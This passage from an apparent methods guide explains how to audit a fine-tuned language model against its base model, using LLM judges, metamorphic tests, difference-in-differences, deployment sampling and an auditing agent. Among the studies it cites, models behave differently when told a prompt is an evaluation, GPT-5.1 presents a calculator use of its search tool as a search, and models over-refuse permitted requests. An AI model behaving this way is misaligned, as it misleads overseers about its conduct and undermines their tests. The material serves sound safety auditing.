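An LLM judge can apply a policy or an answer key to far more responses than people could read, but two judges may interpret the same rule differently. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a response that left out both but covered many other subjects. OpenAI's o3 judged that the response complied with the Model Spec because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established science broke the rule on factual accuracy. In Rhodes and Singer's tests, changing the judge moved one model's compliance score by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the ranking of models hardly changed.

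The scoring rule can also hide an effect of safety training. Rhodes and Singer excluded refusals from their compliance score, so a model could raise its score by refusing more often. To check this, they counted every refusal as a violation, and the scores of three models on the Model Spec fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points out of 100. That effect was small, but it could be much larger when comparing a base model that rarely refuses with a fine-tuned model that often does. An auditor should therefore report refusals separately.

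#### Human review

People can apply unwritten expectations and check the automated oracles. Rhodes and Singer used a panel to decide which obligations apply to an AI system, then asked an expert to judge 60 of the same cases without seeing the panel's decisions. The expert accepted 94.4% of the obligations that the panel had kept from AI companies' policies, but only 50% of those from analytical reports on finance. The automated selection was therefore much less reliable on documents that were not written for AI systems.

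Sixty items is a small sample, and with only one expert, we can't know how often a second would have agreed. People also make mistakes when they review a machine's output. Barr and colleagues cite a study of Daikon, a tool that infers rules about a program from its behaviour, in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules it produced.

No single way of judging answers covers a whole audit. It is reasonable to use known answers where they exist, a policy and an LLM judge for most other prompts, and human reviewers for a random sample and for cases where the judges disagree. Metamorphic relations, rules about how a controlled change in the prompt should affect the answer, add a check that needs no answer key.

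### Intended changes, side effects and missing changes

With a policy and an oracle, the auditor can sort each result by whether the developer wanted a change and whether one occurred:

| | Change observed | Change absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Change intended** | The training worked here. The base model gives instructions for a nerve agent and the fine-tuned model refuses. | The training fell short. Both models give the instructions. |
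| **No change intended** | The training had a side effect. The base model lists plants that are poisonous to dogs and the fine-tuned model refuses. | The behaviour survived. Both models list the plants, correctly or with the same mistake. |

If safety training failed to produce an intended change, that is also a finding, and possibly the most serious one. A search for disagreements will miss it because both models behave alike. The auditor has to start from the policy, list what should have changed, and test those points directly.

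Rhodes and Singer's results suggest that such gaps can be common. They tested a version of GPT-5.5 released four months after the edition of the Model Spec they used. It broke the Spec's hard rules in 31.7% of tests, half of which put the model under adversarial pressure. The true rate is probably lower, because the extracted rules often omitted qualifications from the original text. They also didn't compare the model with a base model, so the figure doesn't show how far training had already reduced the violations.

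OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from its policy. An intended change may be missing because training has not caught up with a policy revision or did not cover the situation. Training can also have side effects, accidentally teaching behaviour that conflicts with the policy. Unexpected generalisation from training can cause either problem. Because policies change, the auditor should use the edition that applied when the developer trained the model. Rhodes and Singer tested a version of GPT-4o that was 16 months older than the Model Spec they judged it by, so it may have violated some rules that did not exist when it was trained.

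A side effect is not always harmful. Pope and colleagues compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on reasoning produced by DeepSeek R1. As expected, the trained version worked through prompts step by step. It also rejected harmful ideas more consistently and was more favourable to human supervision, perhaps because DeepSeek's own training had shaped that reasoning. In another comparison, they changed ten facts stored in a Llama 3 8B model, including one about Albania's capital. The edited model began mentioning Albania and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. All of these unplanned changes would fall in the same cell of the table, so the auditor still has to judge which are good, bad or merely odd.

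Some differences, such as more frequent use of tables, may not matter to anyone. Kempf and colleagues proposed assessing reported differences by whether they generalise, how interesting they are and how abstractly they are described. Which differences are interesting depends on the purpose of the audit. It is best to set this standard before seeing the results, so that it is harder to adjust it to fit a striking example.

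### When both models agree

In the 1980s, some engineers proposed testing safety-critical software by having two teams write the same program, running both versions on many cases, and accepting the output whenever the versions agreed. This works only if separately written programs rarely make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson designed their experiment to test that assumption. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. Every program passed more than 99% of the same million tests, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, only about 126 tests would have had more than one failure. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

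Some of the shared faults came from difficult parts of the problem. For instance, several students overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Two programs that fail on the same test may give different wrong results, so comparing them would catch some of these failures, but not those where the wrong results matched.

Compilers have a better record. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong result for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most of the bugs were in stages that work on a compiler's internal version of the program, which differs greatly between compilers. They acknowledge that their method would miss a mistake that every compiler made.

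A base model and its fine-tuned version are far less independent than the student programs or the compilers, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. If the base model learned a common misconception from web text, the fine-tuned model will probably repeat it unless post-training corrected it. When the two models agree, the auditor learns that post-training did not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

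Disagreement still helps locate problems. When Zhang and colleagues compared the five OpenAI models, the judges found fault with all five answers on 9.7% of high-disagreement requests, but on only 0.7% of low-disagreement ones. In one low-disagreement case, every model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because the Model Spec told models to present views from across the spectrum. The refusals also fit the spec's emphasis on factual accuracy, so the case may equally show a conflict within the spec. Either way, comparing the models with each other would not have revealed the problem.

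An auditor can estimate how common shared faults are by checking a random sample of the prompts on which both models agree, using known answers or human review. If the auditor finds no errors in n independent checks, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding no errors in 300 agreements would therefore put the rate of shared faults below about 1% for prompts of that kind, as long as the known answers or human reviewers are reliable. Another language model is a weaker check, even an unrelated one, because it may have learned the same misconceptions from the same web text.

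## Testing how each model reacts to a controlled change of input

In metamorphic testing, a method from software testing, an auditor changes a prompt in one known way and checks whether the model responds to the change as it should. If a model refuses a question but answers a paraphrase of it, one of the two responses is probably wrong, and the auditor can tell this without knowing the correct response. Testing each model this way can reveal faults that both share, which comparing their responses to the same prompt would miss.

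### Metamorphic relations

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method for programs whose results are hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route of length 34 from a to c is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from c to a must have the same length, so a tester can swap the end points, run the program again and compare the lengths. The tester can also pick a point b on the route, run the program from c to b and from b to a, and check that the two lengths add up to 34. In the example, these extra runs expose a fault that the first run does not.

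The rule that links the runs is called a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

R_i(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)),

where f is the program and x₁ to xₙ are two or more inputs. Whenever the relation R_i holds between the inputs, the relation R_o should hold between the outputs. The tester begins with a source input, x₁, and changes it to make a follow-up input, x₂. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives squaring as a simple example: if x₂ = −x₁, the two squares should be equal. A program that returns 49 for 7 and 48 for −7 must have a fault, even if the tester doesn't know which result is wrong.

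The same approach works on language models. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, gave GPT-4o a passage stating that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, then asked which features glaciers form. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", because the passage didn't contain the answer. After they added extra spaces to the text, GPT-4o answered "cirque".

An answer can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. A program that returns 50 for both 7 and −7 passes the squaring test, although the correct answer is 49. In their larger study, Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open-weight models, using questions with known answers. In about 27% of the tests, the relation held although the answer to the source input was wrong. In another 11%, the relation failed although that answer was right, so the answer to the follow-up input was probably wrong. Metamorphic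 tests and answer keys therefore each find some faults that the other misses.

### Relations for a safety audit

Most of the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected from earlier research require the output to stay the same. The next most common kind requires it to differ. A safety audit needs both kinds, as these invented examples show:

| Change to the prompt | What should happen | Example |
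|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The model still answers, or still refuses | "List plants that are poisonous to dogs" becomes "Which plants can poison a dog?" |
| Irrelevant name | The advice stays the same | The person asking about a tenancy dispute is called Aisha instead of Emily |
| Language | The decision and the facts stay the same | The question about plants is in Hindi instead of English |
| Harmless purpose | A refusal becomes an answer | "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" becomes "How can I stop my dog eating poisonous plants?" |
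| Mention of a test | The model still answers, or still refuses | The prompt begins by saying that it is part of an evaluation |

Each relation holds only under certain conditions, just as the shortest-route test needs links that work in both directions. Changing the language of a question should not change which plants the model says are poisonous, but it might reasonably change which emergency number the model suggests. The right relation also depends on what the auditor measures. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review, which should leave its label as "positive". If the model returned a numerical score instead, the score might rightly go up.

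Models often break these relations. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, reports that safety labels for the same prompt differed between languages about 90% of the time. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against Black people but listed slurs against Asian Americans in all five runs. However, the first prompt asked for slurs that "I can use" and the second for slurs that "will be used", which sounds more like a request for information, so the change of group may not have caused the change of answer. To find the cause, an auditor has to change one thing at a time.

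### How often a broken relation is a false alarm

When Cho and colleagues checked a sample of broken relations by hand, 62% were real faults and about 38% were false alarms. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The paper's introduction can be misread because it reports a "true positive (FP) rate of around 60%", and FP normally stands for false positive. The results section and Terragni's later article both make clear that this figure refers to real faults. The introduction also gives the number of violations as 937, while the results section puts the sample at 967.

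The most common cause was a badly changed input. One automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, so a different answer proved little. In other cases, the error came from the software that compared the answers. It could treat "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, although both are correct.

Automated safety tests can produce far more false alarms than real failures. Moshood and colleagues started with 97 harmful requests and used software to generate 1,836 variants, for example by paraphrasing the requests or changing the group they mentioned. They gave both sets to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and classified each response by a majority vote of three automated judges. The judges flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with a variant. Human reviewers confirmed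 only 19 of them (6.1%). In 159 cases (51%), the variant no longer had the original's harmful intent, so answering it may have been appropriate. In most of the others, the reviewers did not think the model had really complied.

In an earlier check of 150 sampled variants, 89% kept the harmful intent of the original, but among the flagged cases only 28% did. This makes sense if the models mostly refuse the variants that are still harmful and answer the ones that have become harmless, because most flagged cases would then come from faulty variants. An auditor therefore has to check the flagged pairs directly, even when the prompts look good on average. Moshood and colleagues did not review the unflagged cases, so the judges may also have missed some real failures.

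The expected relation between answers can also fail by chance. Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and only 28% failed in all ten runs. Comparing refusal rates over several answers is therefore safer than comparing single answers.

### Subtracting the base model's reaction

A broken relation shows that the fine-tuned model reacts badly to a change in input, but not that post-training caused the reaction. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* that the scores of instruction-tuned models fell sharply on altered versions of standard test problems. Before attributing such a fall to post-training, an auditor has to check whether the base model's score falls less on the same problems.

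The auditor can measure how each model reacts to the change and subtract one reaction from the other:

(tuned B − tuned A) − (base B − base A)

A is the source prompt, B is the follow-up, and each term is a rate, such as the percentage of answers that are refusals. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses 40% of the time on A and 55% on B, while the base model refuses 10% and 20%. The fine-tuned model's reaction is 15 percentage points and the base model's is 10, so the fine-tuned model's is 5 points larger. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences.

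The subtraction removes anything that stays constant for a model or for a version of the prompt. To see why, write the rate for model m on version v as

rate(m, v) = c + a_m + b_v + g_mv,

where c is a shared starting level, a_m is the model's general tendency to refuse, b_v is the effect of the version on both models, and g_mv is whatever is particular to that model on that version. The terms c, a_m and b_v all cancel, leaving only the g terms. Suppose, for example, that a judge mistakes some of the base model's rambling for refusals, which adds 5 points to its rate on both A and B. The base model's reaction is still 10 points. If a clumsy paraphrase makes the request sound more alarming to both models by the same amount, that cancels too.

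The same words can mean different things to the two models, and comparing their reactions does not remove that difference. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares how a base model and its fine-tuned version react to a wrong answer in the prompt. The researchers usually introduced the wrong answer with "I believe the answer is", but a base model has no settled convention that "I" means the user, so for this comparison they stated it as a plain fact. The base model already had components that carried the wrong answer forward, and the effect of these components was generally about a third larger in the fine-tuned model. If the researchers had tested only the fine-tuned model, they might have attributed the whole mechanism to post-training.

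Comparing changes in refusal rates can also mislead when a rate is near 0% or 100%. A model that refuses 98% of the time on A can rise by at most 2 points on B, however strongly the change affects it. Some researchers compare odds instead of percentages, which can change which model appears to have reacted more. It is best to report all four rates so readers can see where the difference comes from.

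A difference of zero means only that the two models reacted equally to the change. If both refuse 20 percentage points more often when the user is called Aisha, the difference is zero even though both have a serious fault. An audit should therefore also report the fine-tuned model's own reaction.

The result may also depend on the wording of the change. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines how models internally represent the difference between evaluation and ordinary use. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the represented difference grows or shrinks with model size, and the researchers could reproduce either result by changing the wording. Averaging over several wordings solved the problem, while adding more test questions did not.

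### An experiment with Olmo 3

Burnat and Davidson applied this approach to a real pair of models, the base and fine-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, to test whether mentioning an evaluation changes a model's behaviour. The 20 tasks ranged from writing malware to summarising *Pride and Prejudice*, and each had two wordings. One of three statements preceded each task: that the request was part of an internal safety evaluation, that a user had sent it in a live interaction, or that it was a standalone request. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. Each checkpoint produced 840 answers, 280 for each statement. The LLM judge saw the task and the answer but not the statement, so the statement could not bias it directly.

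The judge classified these percentages of the answers as refusals and as harmful. The rest were off topic or continued the prompt instead of responding to it.

| | Evaluation | Live use | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, refusals | 25.7 | 36.4 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, refusals | 59.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| Base model, harmful answers | 26.1 | 20.4 | 19.6 |
| Fine-tuned model, harmful answers | 3.6 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

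The fine-tuned model refused 4.3 points more often under evaluation than in live use, while the base model refused 10.7 points less often. The difference between their reactions is therefore

(59.3 − 55.0) − (25.7 − 36.4) = 4.3 + 10.7 = 15.0 points.

Post-training raised the refusal rate by 33.6 points under evaluation but by only 18.6 points in live use. An auditor with only the fine-tuned model would have seen the 4.3-point difference and might have dismissed it as noise.

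The statistical evidence is weak, however. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers often treat values below 0.05 as significant. The p-value was 0.141 for the fine-tuned model's reaction and 0.011 for the base model's. The main test of whether post-training changed the reaction compared evaluation with the neutral statement, not with live use. There, the fine-tuned model's reaction was 11.8 points larger than the base model's, with a p-value of 0.050, or 0.062 under a second method that repeatedly resampled the 20 tasks. For harmful answers, the two methods gave p-values of 0.025 and 0.18. Burnat and Davidson describe the work as a pilot and plan a full study with 480 tasks.

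On the tasks that leaned towards harm, about 51% of the fine-tuned model's outputs were empty, and the judge was instructed to count an empty output as a refusal. The model also continued the prompt instead of answering in 35% to 45% of cases, which is odd for a chat model and may mean that the prompt format did not suit it. If the statement about evaluation made empty outputs more common, the subtraction would count a formatting problem as caution. The word "safety" in that statement might also have made the model more careful, independently of the claim that the request was a test. Burnat and Davidson did not check whether these statements affect a model more than an ordinary paraphrase does, and left that for later work.

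Olmo 3's reaction seems atypical of chat models. Burnat and Davidson gave the same prompts to four other chat models, from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and all four refused 7 to 20 points less often under evaluation than in live use. The experiment did not include their base models, so we can't tell what post-training did to their reactions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tried an explicit "being tested" cue on 35 open models and found that instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen 2 families reacted most, though not all in the same direction. Testing the checkpoints between stages could show where Olmo 3's reaction changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tracks related measures across the model's base, supervised, preference-trained and reasoning checkpoints.

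### How much the result depends on the judge

Burnat and Davidson also had a second judge, Meta's Llama Guard 3, label all 5,040 answers from the six models. To compare the judges, they used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.42 for the fine-tuned Olmo 3 and 0.04 for the base model. For the other four models, it ranged from −0.24 to 0.24.

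The judges disagreed largely because the first assessed whether the model had helped with the harmful task, while the second assessed whether the text contained unsafe material. Llama Guard sometimes marked a refusal as unsafe because the refusal named the harmful task. It also labeled 45% of empty answers unsafe, and Burnat and Davidson overrode those labels.

With Llama Guard as the second judge, the fine-tuned Olmo 3 still gave fewer harmful answers under evaluation than in live use, but the gap shrank from 3.6 points to 2.5. Its reaction no longer differed significantly from the base model's (p = 0.159), and most of the contrasts with the other chat models also lost significance. The 15-point difference in refusals was not retested, because Llama Guard labelled answers only as safe or unsafe.

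A judge that works better on one model than on the other can create a difference that isn't there. Suppose a judge recognises a share s of real refusals and wrongly labels a share f of the other answers as refusals. If the true refusal rate is p, the judge reports

sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

When the auditor subtracts A from B, f cancels out, but the measured reaction is only (s − f) times the true one. If s − f is 0.9 for the fine-tuned model and 0.5 for the base model, a true reaction of 10 points in both will look like 9 points and 5 points. The auditor will then see a 4-point difference between the models that does not exist.

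Refusals are usually easier to judge than harmful answers. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compares two LLM judges with human labels for 185 responses, and reports kappas of 0.92 and 0.95 for refusals and 0.78 and 0.76 for unsafe compliance. Agreement also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports kappas for refusal of about 0.9 on violence and extremism, but only about 0.5 on operational misuse, even though the judges gave the same label there about 99% of the time. Kappa can be this low when one label is rare. If two judges each call 1% of answers refusals and agree on 99% of all answers, kappa is about 0.5, because they would agree on about 98% by chance. An auditor should report the raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside kappa.

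Even a single judge model can label the same output differently when its instructions are reworded. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a test of one judge model with three differently worded sets of instructions. Over about 2.5 million outputs, the average kappa between the versions was 0.75. All three versions agreed on 80% of the outputs labelled as compliance, but on only 62% of those labelled as refusals.

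These disagreements matter more for close comparisons than for broad trends. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), four automated measures agreed only moderately (kappa 0.56), but showed generally similar trends when averaged over many answers. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) found that, on every benchmark tested, changing only the test configuration could reverse which of two models looked safer. A difference of differences is often small, so it is more like a close comparison. An auditor should use the same judge and instructions for all four sets of answers, and have people label a random sample from each set to estimate s and f for each model. If the judge's errors differ between the models, the auditor can correct the four rates before subtracting.

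## Finding inputs on which the two models disagree

A comparison can reveal a change only if at least one prompt elicits it. Auditors can take prompts from real conversations, write them based on the developer's policy, or search for ones that make the two models disagree. This choice affects which changes auditors can find and whether they can estimate how common those changes are.

### From random characters to realistic prompts

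McKeeman faced a similar choice when testing compilers. A compiler rejects random characters almost immediately, so they test only its first few steps. To reach deeper, McKeeman's team generated tests at seven levels of quality. The last column of this table gives an invented equivalent for prompts:

| Level | Test program | Comparable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | "xq7 lp# dd0" |
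| 2 | Valid words and symbols in random order | "dog of plant the eat" |
| 3 | Correct grammar | "The plant barks its purple dogs." |
| 4 | Declared variables and matching types as well | "My dog ate a plant." |
| 5 | No violations that show before the program runs | "Is this plant poisonous?" |
| 6 | No violations while it runs either | "Is foxglove poisonous to dogs?" |
| 7 | Resembles a program that someone might write | "my dog just chewed a foxglove leaf, she seems fine, do i need to ring the vet tonight" |

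Even the low levels exposed some bugs. One compiler crashed on an overly long line, and another on the number 1E1000. The first interesting comparisons came at level 4, where some programs compiled and ran. Level 7 mattered partly because engineers dismissed strange tests with replies such as "Nobody would do that."

Low-level prompts, such as strings of random characters, are less useful for comparing language models. A base model will probably continue the string, while an assistant asks what the user meant. The two disagree almost every time, but the auditor learns little about safety training. Most prompts in an audit should therefore come from levels 6 and 7, with a few from lower levels to check for crashes and endless repetition.

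Software testers also measure coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. This measure doesn't work for neural networks, which run much the same code on every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input could run all of a network's code while activating fewer than 10% of its neurons. It makes more sense for an audit to record which subjects, languages, kinds of request and policy rules its prompts have covered.

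### Sampling real conversations

The easiest way to get realistic prompts is to use ones that people have already sent. WildChat, the public collection that Kempf and colleagues used, contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and agreed to let the collectors publish their chats with identifying details removed.

OpenAI uses recent conversations with its own users to predict how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. LLM judges counted unwanted behaviours in these replies, and the team compared the counts with those from real use after release. The method predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some kind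 of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Prompts that OpenAI had selected because they caused trouble in the past predicted it in only 7.

A broad sample can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. For example, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web search tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Williams and colleagues found that an automated review of the simulated conversations would have caught this before release. However, the predicted frequencies can be badly wrong. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases of this behavior per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. The team attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

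Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of its conversations with recent OpenAI models. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks than for the rest. WildChat has little material of that sort. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

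Real conversations also look less like tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell test records from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the records from real conversations. Some models change their behaviour when a prompt mentions an evaluation, so an obvious test may misrepresent how a model behaves in ordinary use.

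These studies compared one assistant with another. When one of the models is a base model, another assistant's replies earlier in the conversation can act like the worked examples in URIAL. If one of those replies is a refusal, the base model may imitate it. An auditor can avoid this by using only the first message of each conversation, but would then miss changes that appear later.

Comparing models on ordinary prompts can also miss a narrow change. Kempf and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 2 9B with a version trained to assume that the user is a woman. This version makes the assumption when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but the comparison on 1,000 WildChat prompts didn't reveal it. An LLM judge rated only 57 of those prompts as likely to bring the assumption out. The team then sampled 200 answers from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers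 made the assumption, and the models didn't differ significantly. More samples of the same kind of prompt would probably not have revealed the change.

The best set of prompts depends on what fine-tuning changed, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. Pope and colleagues used the same prompt sets on several pairs of models. For the model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, 108 of 135 proposed differences passed their statistical test on prompts about personality and values. About 25 of 50 passed on prompts that asked for completions about people and other named subjects. For the model with ten edited facts, the second set had the higher pass rate, with 37 of 50 passing compared with 41 of 135 on the first. Auditors are therefore safer using several unrelated sets and reporting the results for each.

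### Building prompts from a policy

Some situations matter a lot to a developer but rarely come up in conversation. To cover them, an auditor can take a rule from the policy, write a request with blanks, and fill the blanks so that some versions break the rule and others are just within what it allows. For a rule against helping with poisoning, the blanks might be the substance, the person or animal at risk, and the reason for asking. Ten substances, four possible victims and five reasons make 200 prompts, and the auditor can see which combinations the audit has covered. This method also works well for finding changes that safety training was meant to make but didn't.

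Zhang and colleagues built their requests similarly, but from pairs of values instead of rules. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models express in real conversations. Language models then turned each pair into a request, plus versions in which the user clearly favours one value. In one request, the user wants a paragraph with no caveats promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs.

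Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and an LLM judge scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. Of about 300,000 sufficiently different requests, more than 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement across most of the models. The team designed the requests to force hard choices, so these numbers don't show how often the models would disagree in ordinary use.

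### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent responses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 gives a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor needs about 3/p responses, which is 30,000 in this case:

| True rate | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 responses | Responses needed for a 95% chance |
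|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 |

Even the largest samples can miss rare behaviors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its own experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages and recommends targeted tests for anything rarer.

Seeing a behaviour once does not show that the models differ. Suppose the fine-tuned model does something once in 10,000 responses and the base model never does it. With 30,000 responses from each, the auditor would expect three cases against none. If both models had the same rate, three cases would all come from one model about a quarter of the time. Six cases would all come from one model only about 3% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least six, the auditor needs about 105,000 responses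 from each model.

These figures assume that every response is an independent draw from the whole range of prompts. A behaviour with an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 might occur every time on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. Sampling a single prompt 30,000 times would almost certainly miss it, while sampling 30,000 different prompts once each would probably catch it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each prompt produces a given behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably as they tested more prompts. This let them forecast the risk for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

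Another way to save samples is to take more prompts from the areas where trouble seems likely, then correct for the imbalance. Suppose 1% of real prompts concern medicines. An auditor tests 5,000 prompts about medicines and 5,000 about everything else, and finds 50 wrongful refusals in the first group and none in the second. Weighting each group by its share of real use gives

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.01%,

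or 1 in 10,000. A plain sample of 10,000 prompts would have contained about one such refusal, which is too few to study. However, finding none in 5,000 prompts is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.06% in the second group, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.07%. The method is good for collecting examples, but the estimate is only as precise as the least-tested group allows.

Auditors can compare the two models' logits in addition to sampled text. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that small shifts in logits can reveal a change even on text unrelated to it.

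### An agent that chooses its own prompts

Human testers don't usually fix all their prompts in advance. They notice something odd and follow it up. The auditing agent from Google DeepMind's interpretability team works in a similar way:

1. The agent's instructions tell it to assume that the two models are identical, and to reject this null hypothesis only on strong evidence, at the 5% significance level. They also warn about randomness, small samples and the tendency to look for confirming evidence.
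2. The agent sends both models a seed prompt, such as a request for ten funny names for a pet hedgehog. It can take up to five samples at a time from each model, which show how much a model's answers vary by themselves.
3. It then explores other subjects with prompts of its own. When it sees a pattern, it states a hypothesis about what differs and when.
4. It tests the hypothesis on new prompts, including ones chosen to prove it wrong.
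5. After at most ten turns, it writes a final report. This describes one difference, with counts from each model, or states that the agent found none.

The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different seed prompt each time. The seeds covered writing, coding, translation, everyday advice and other common requests.

The agent compared several versions of Google's Gemini. It found, for example, that when users asked for help with severe violence, weapons or very dangerous substances without mentioning self-harm, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused and often added the details of suicide and crisis helplines. Gemini 3 Pro refused briefly and mentioned such services only when the user brought up self-harm. Counting refusals would not have revealed this difference.

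The agent also found that, of two smaller models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered unsafe requests with a short stock refusal, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied and otherwise explained its refusal and suggested safe alternatives. Another difference was unrelated to safety. When asked to write a text of exactly 37 words, Gemini 3 Flash got the length right every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed it and lapsed into sentence fragments.

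A language model chose these results as the three most interesting of nearly 50 findings for each pair, and the team confirmed by spot checks that the differences were real. The agent is better at describing what has changed than at identifying exactly when the change appears.

Because the agent collects few samples, its strength is in choosing prompts. If it makes one request per turn, it sees at most 50 responses from each model in a run, so it has at most a 0.5% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary responses. But if that behaviour appears in most replies to questions about weapons, a few such questions will reveal it. Small samples also make chance patterns more likely. An agent that considers dozens of features will sometimes find a convincing difference by luck, such as something one model does in all five samples and the other in none. The agent can guard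 against this by testing the pattern on new prompts.

An auditor would have to adapt this method for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because the null hypothesis that the two are identical is already known to be false. Without changes, the agent might spend all 50 runs reporting that one model doesn't answer questions. The auditor should put the base model's prompts in a suitable template, list the expected differences in the agent's instructions, and ask the agent to report only other differences. Each message in Google DeepMind's setup also started a new conversation, so the agent could not find changes that appear only after several exchanges.

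### Searching automatically for disagreement

Software can also search by altering an input step by step, keeping the changes that make two models' outputs differ more. Pei and colleagues developed an early version, DeepXplore, for image classifiers and similar networks. It calculated how small changes to an ordinary input would affect each network's output, then adjusted the input to move one network away from the answer the others gave. The adjustments were also meant to activate neurons that earlier tests had not, because searching only for disagreement might have found the same fault repeatedly.

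DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 networks, averaging about a second per error on a laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left when shown a picture of a road, but turned right, into a guardrail, when shown a slightly darker version. The networks were supposed to agree, so each disagreement pointed to a probable mistake, as it does with compilers.

The neuron coverage measure was less successful. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) cite a finding that 25 random images could activate nearly all the neurons in a classifier of handwritten digits, so a high score is weak evidence that a test is thorough. Their own program makes random changes to inputs and keeps the changed inputs that produce an internal state far from any recorded earlier.

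Odena and Goodfellow also used their program to compare two copies of a classifier, one calculating with 32-bit numbers and the other with 16-bit numbers. The copies agreed on every image in the standard test set, but the search found a disagreement for 70% of the images it started from.

Language models have the same weakness. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took copies of the same model that used different number formats and searched for inputs that one copy would refuse and the other would answer harmfully. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range and FP16 is more precise, so the copies round their calculations differently. The search succeeded in 84% of attempts on average, from 68% for Llama 2 7B to 96% for Mistral 7B.

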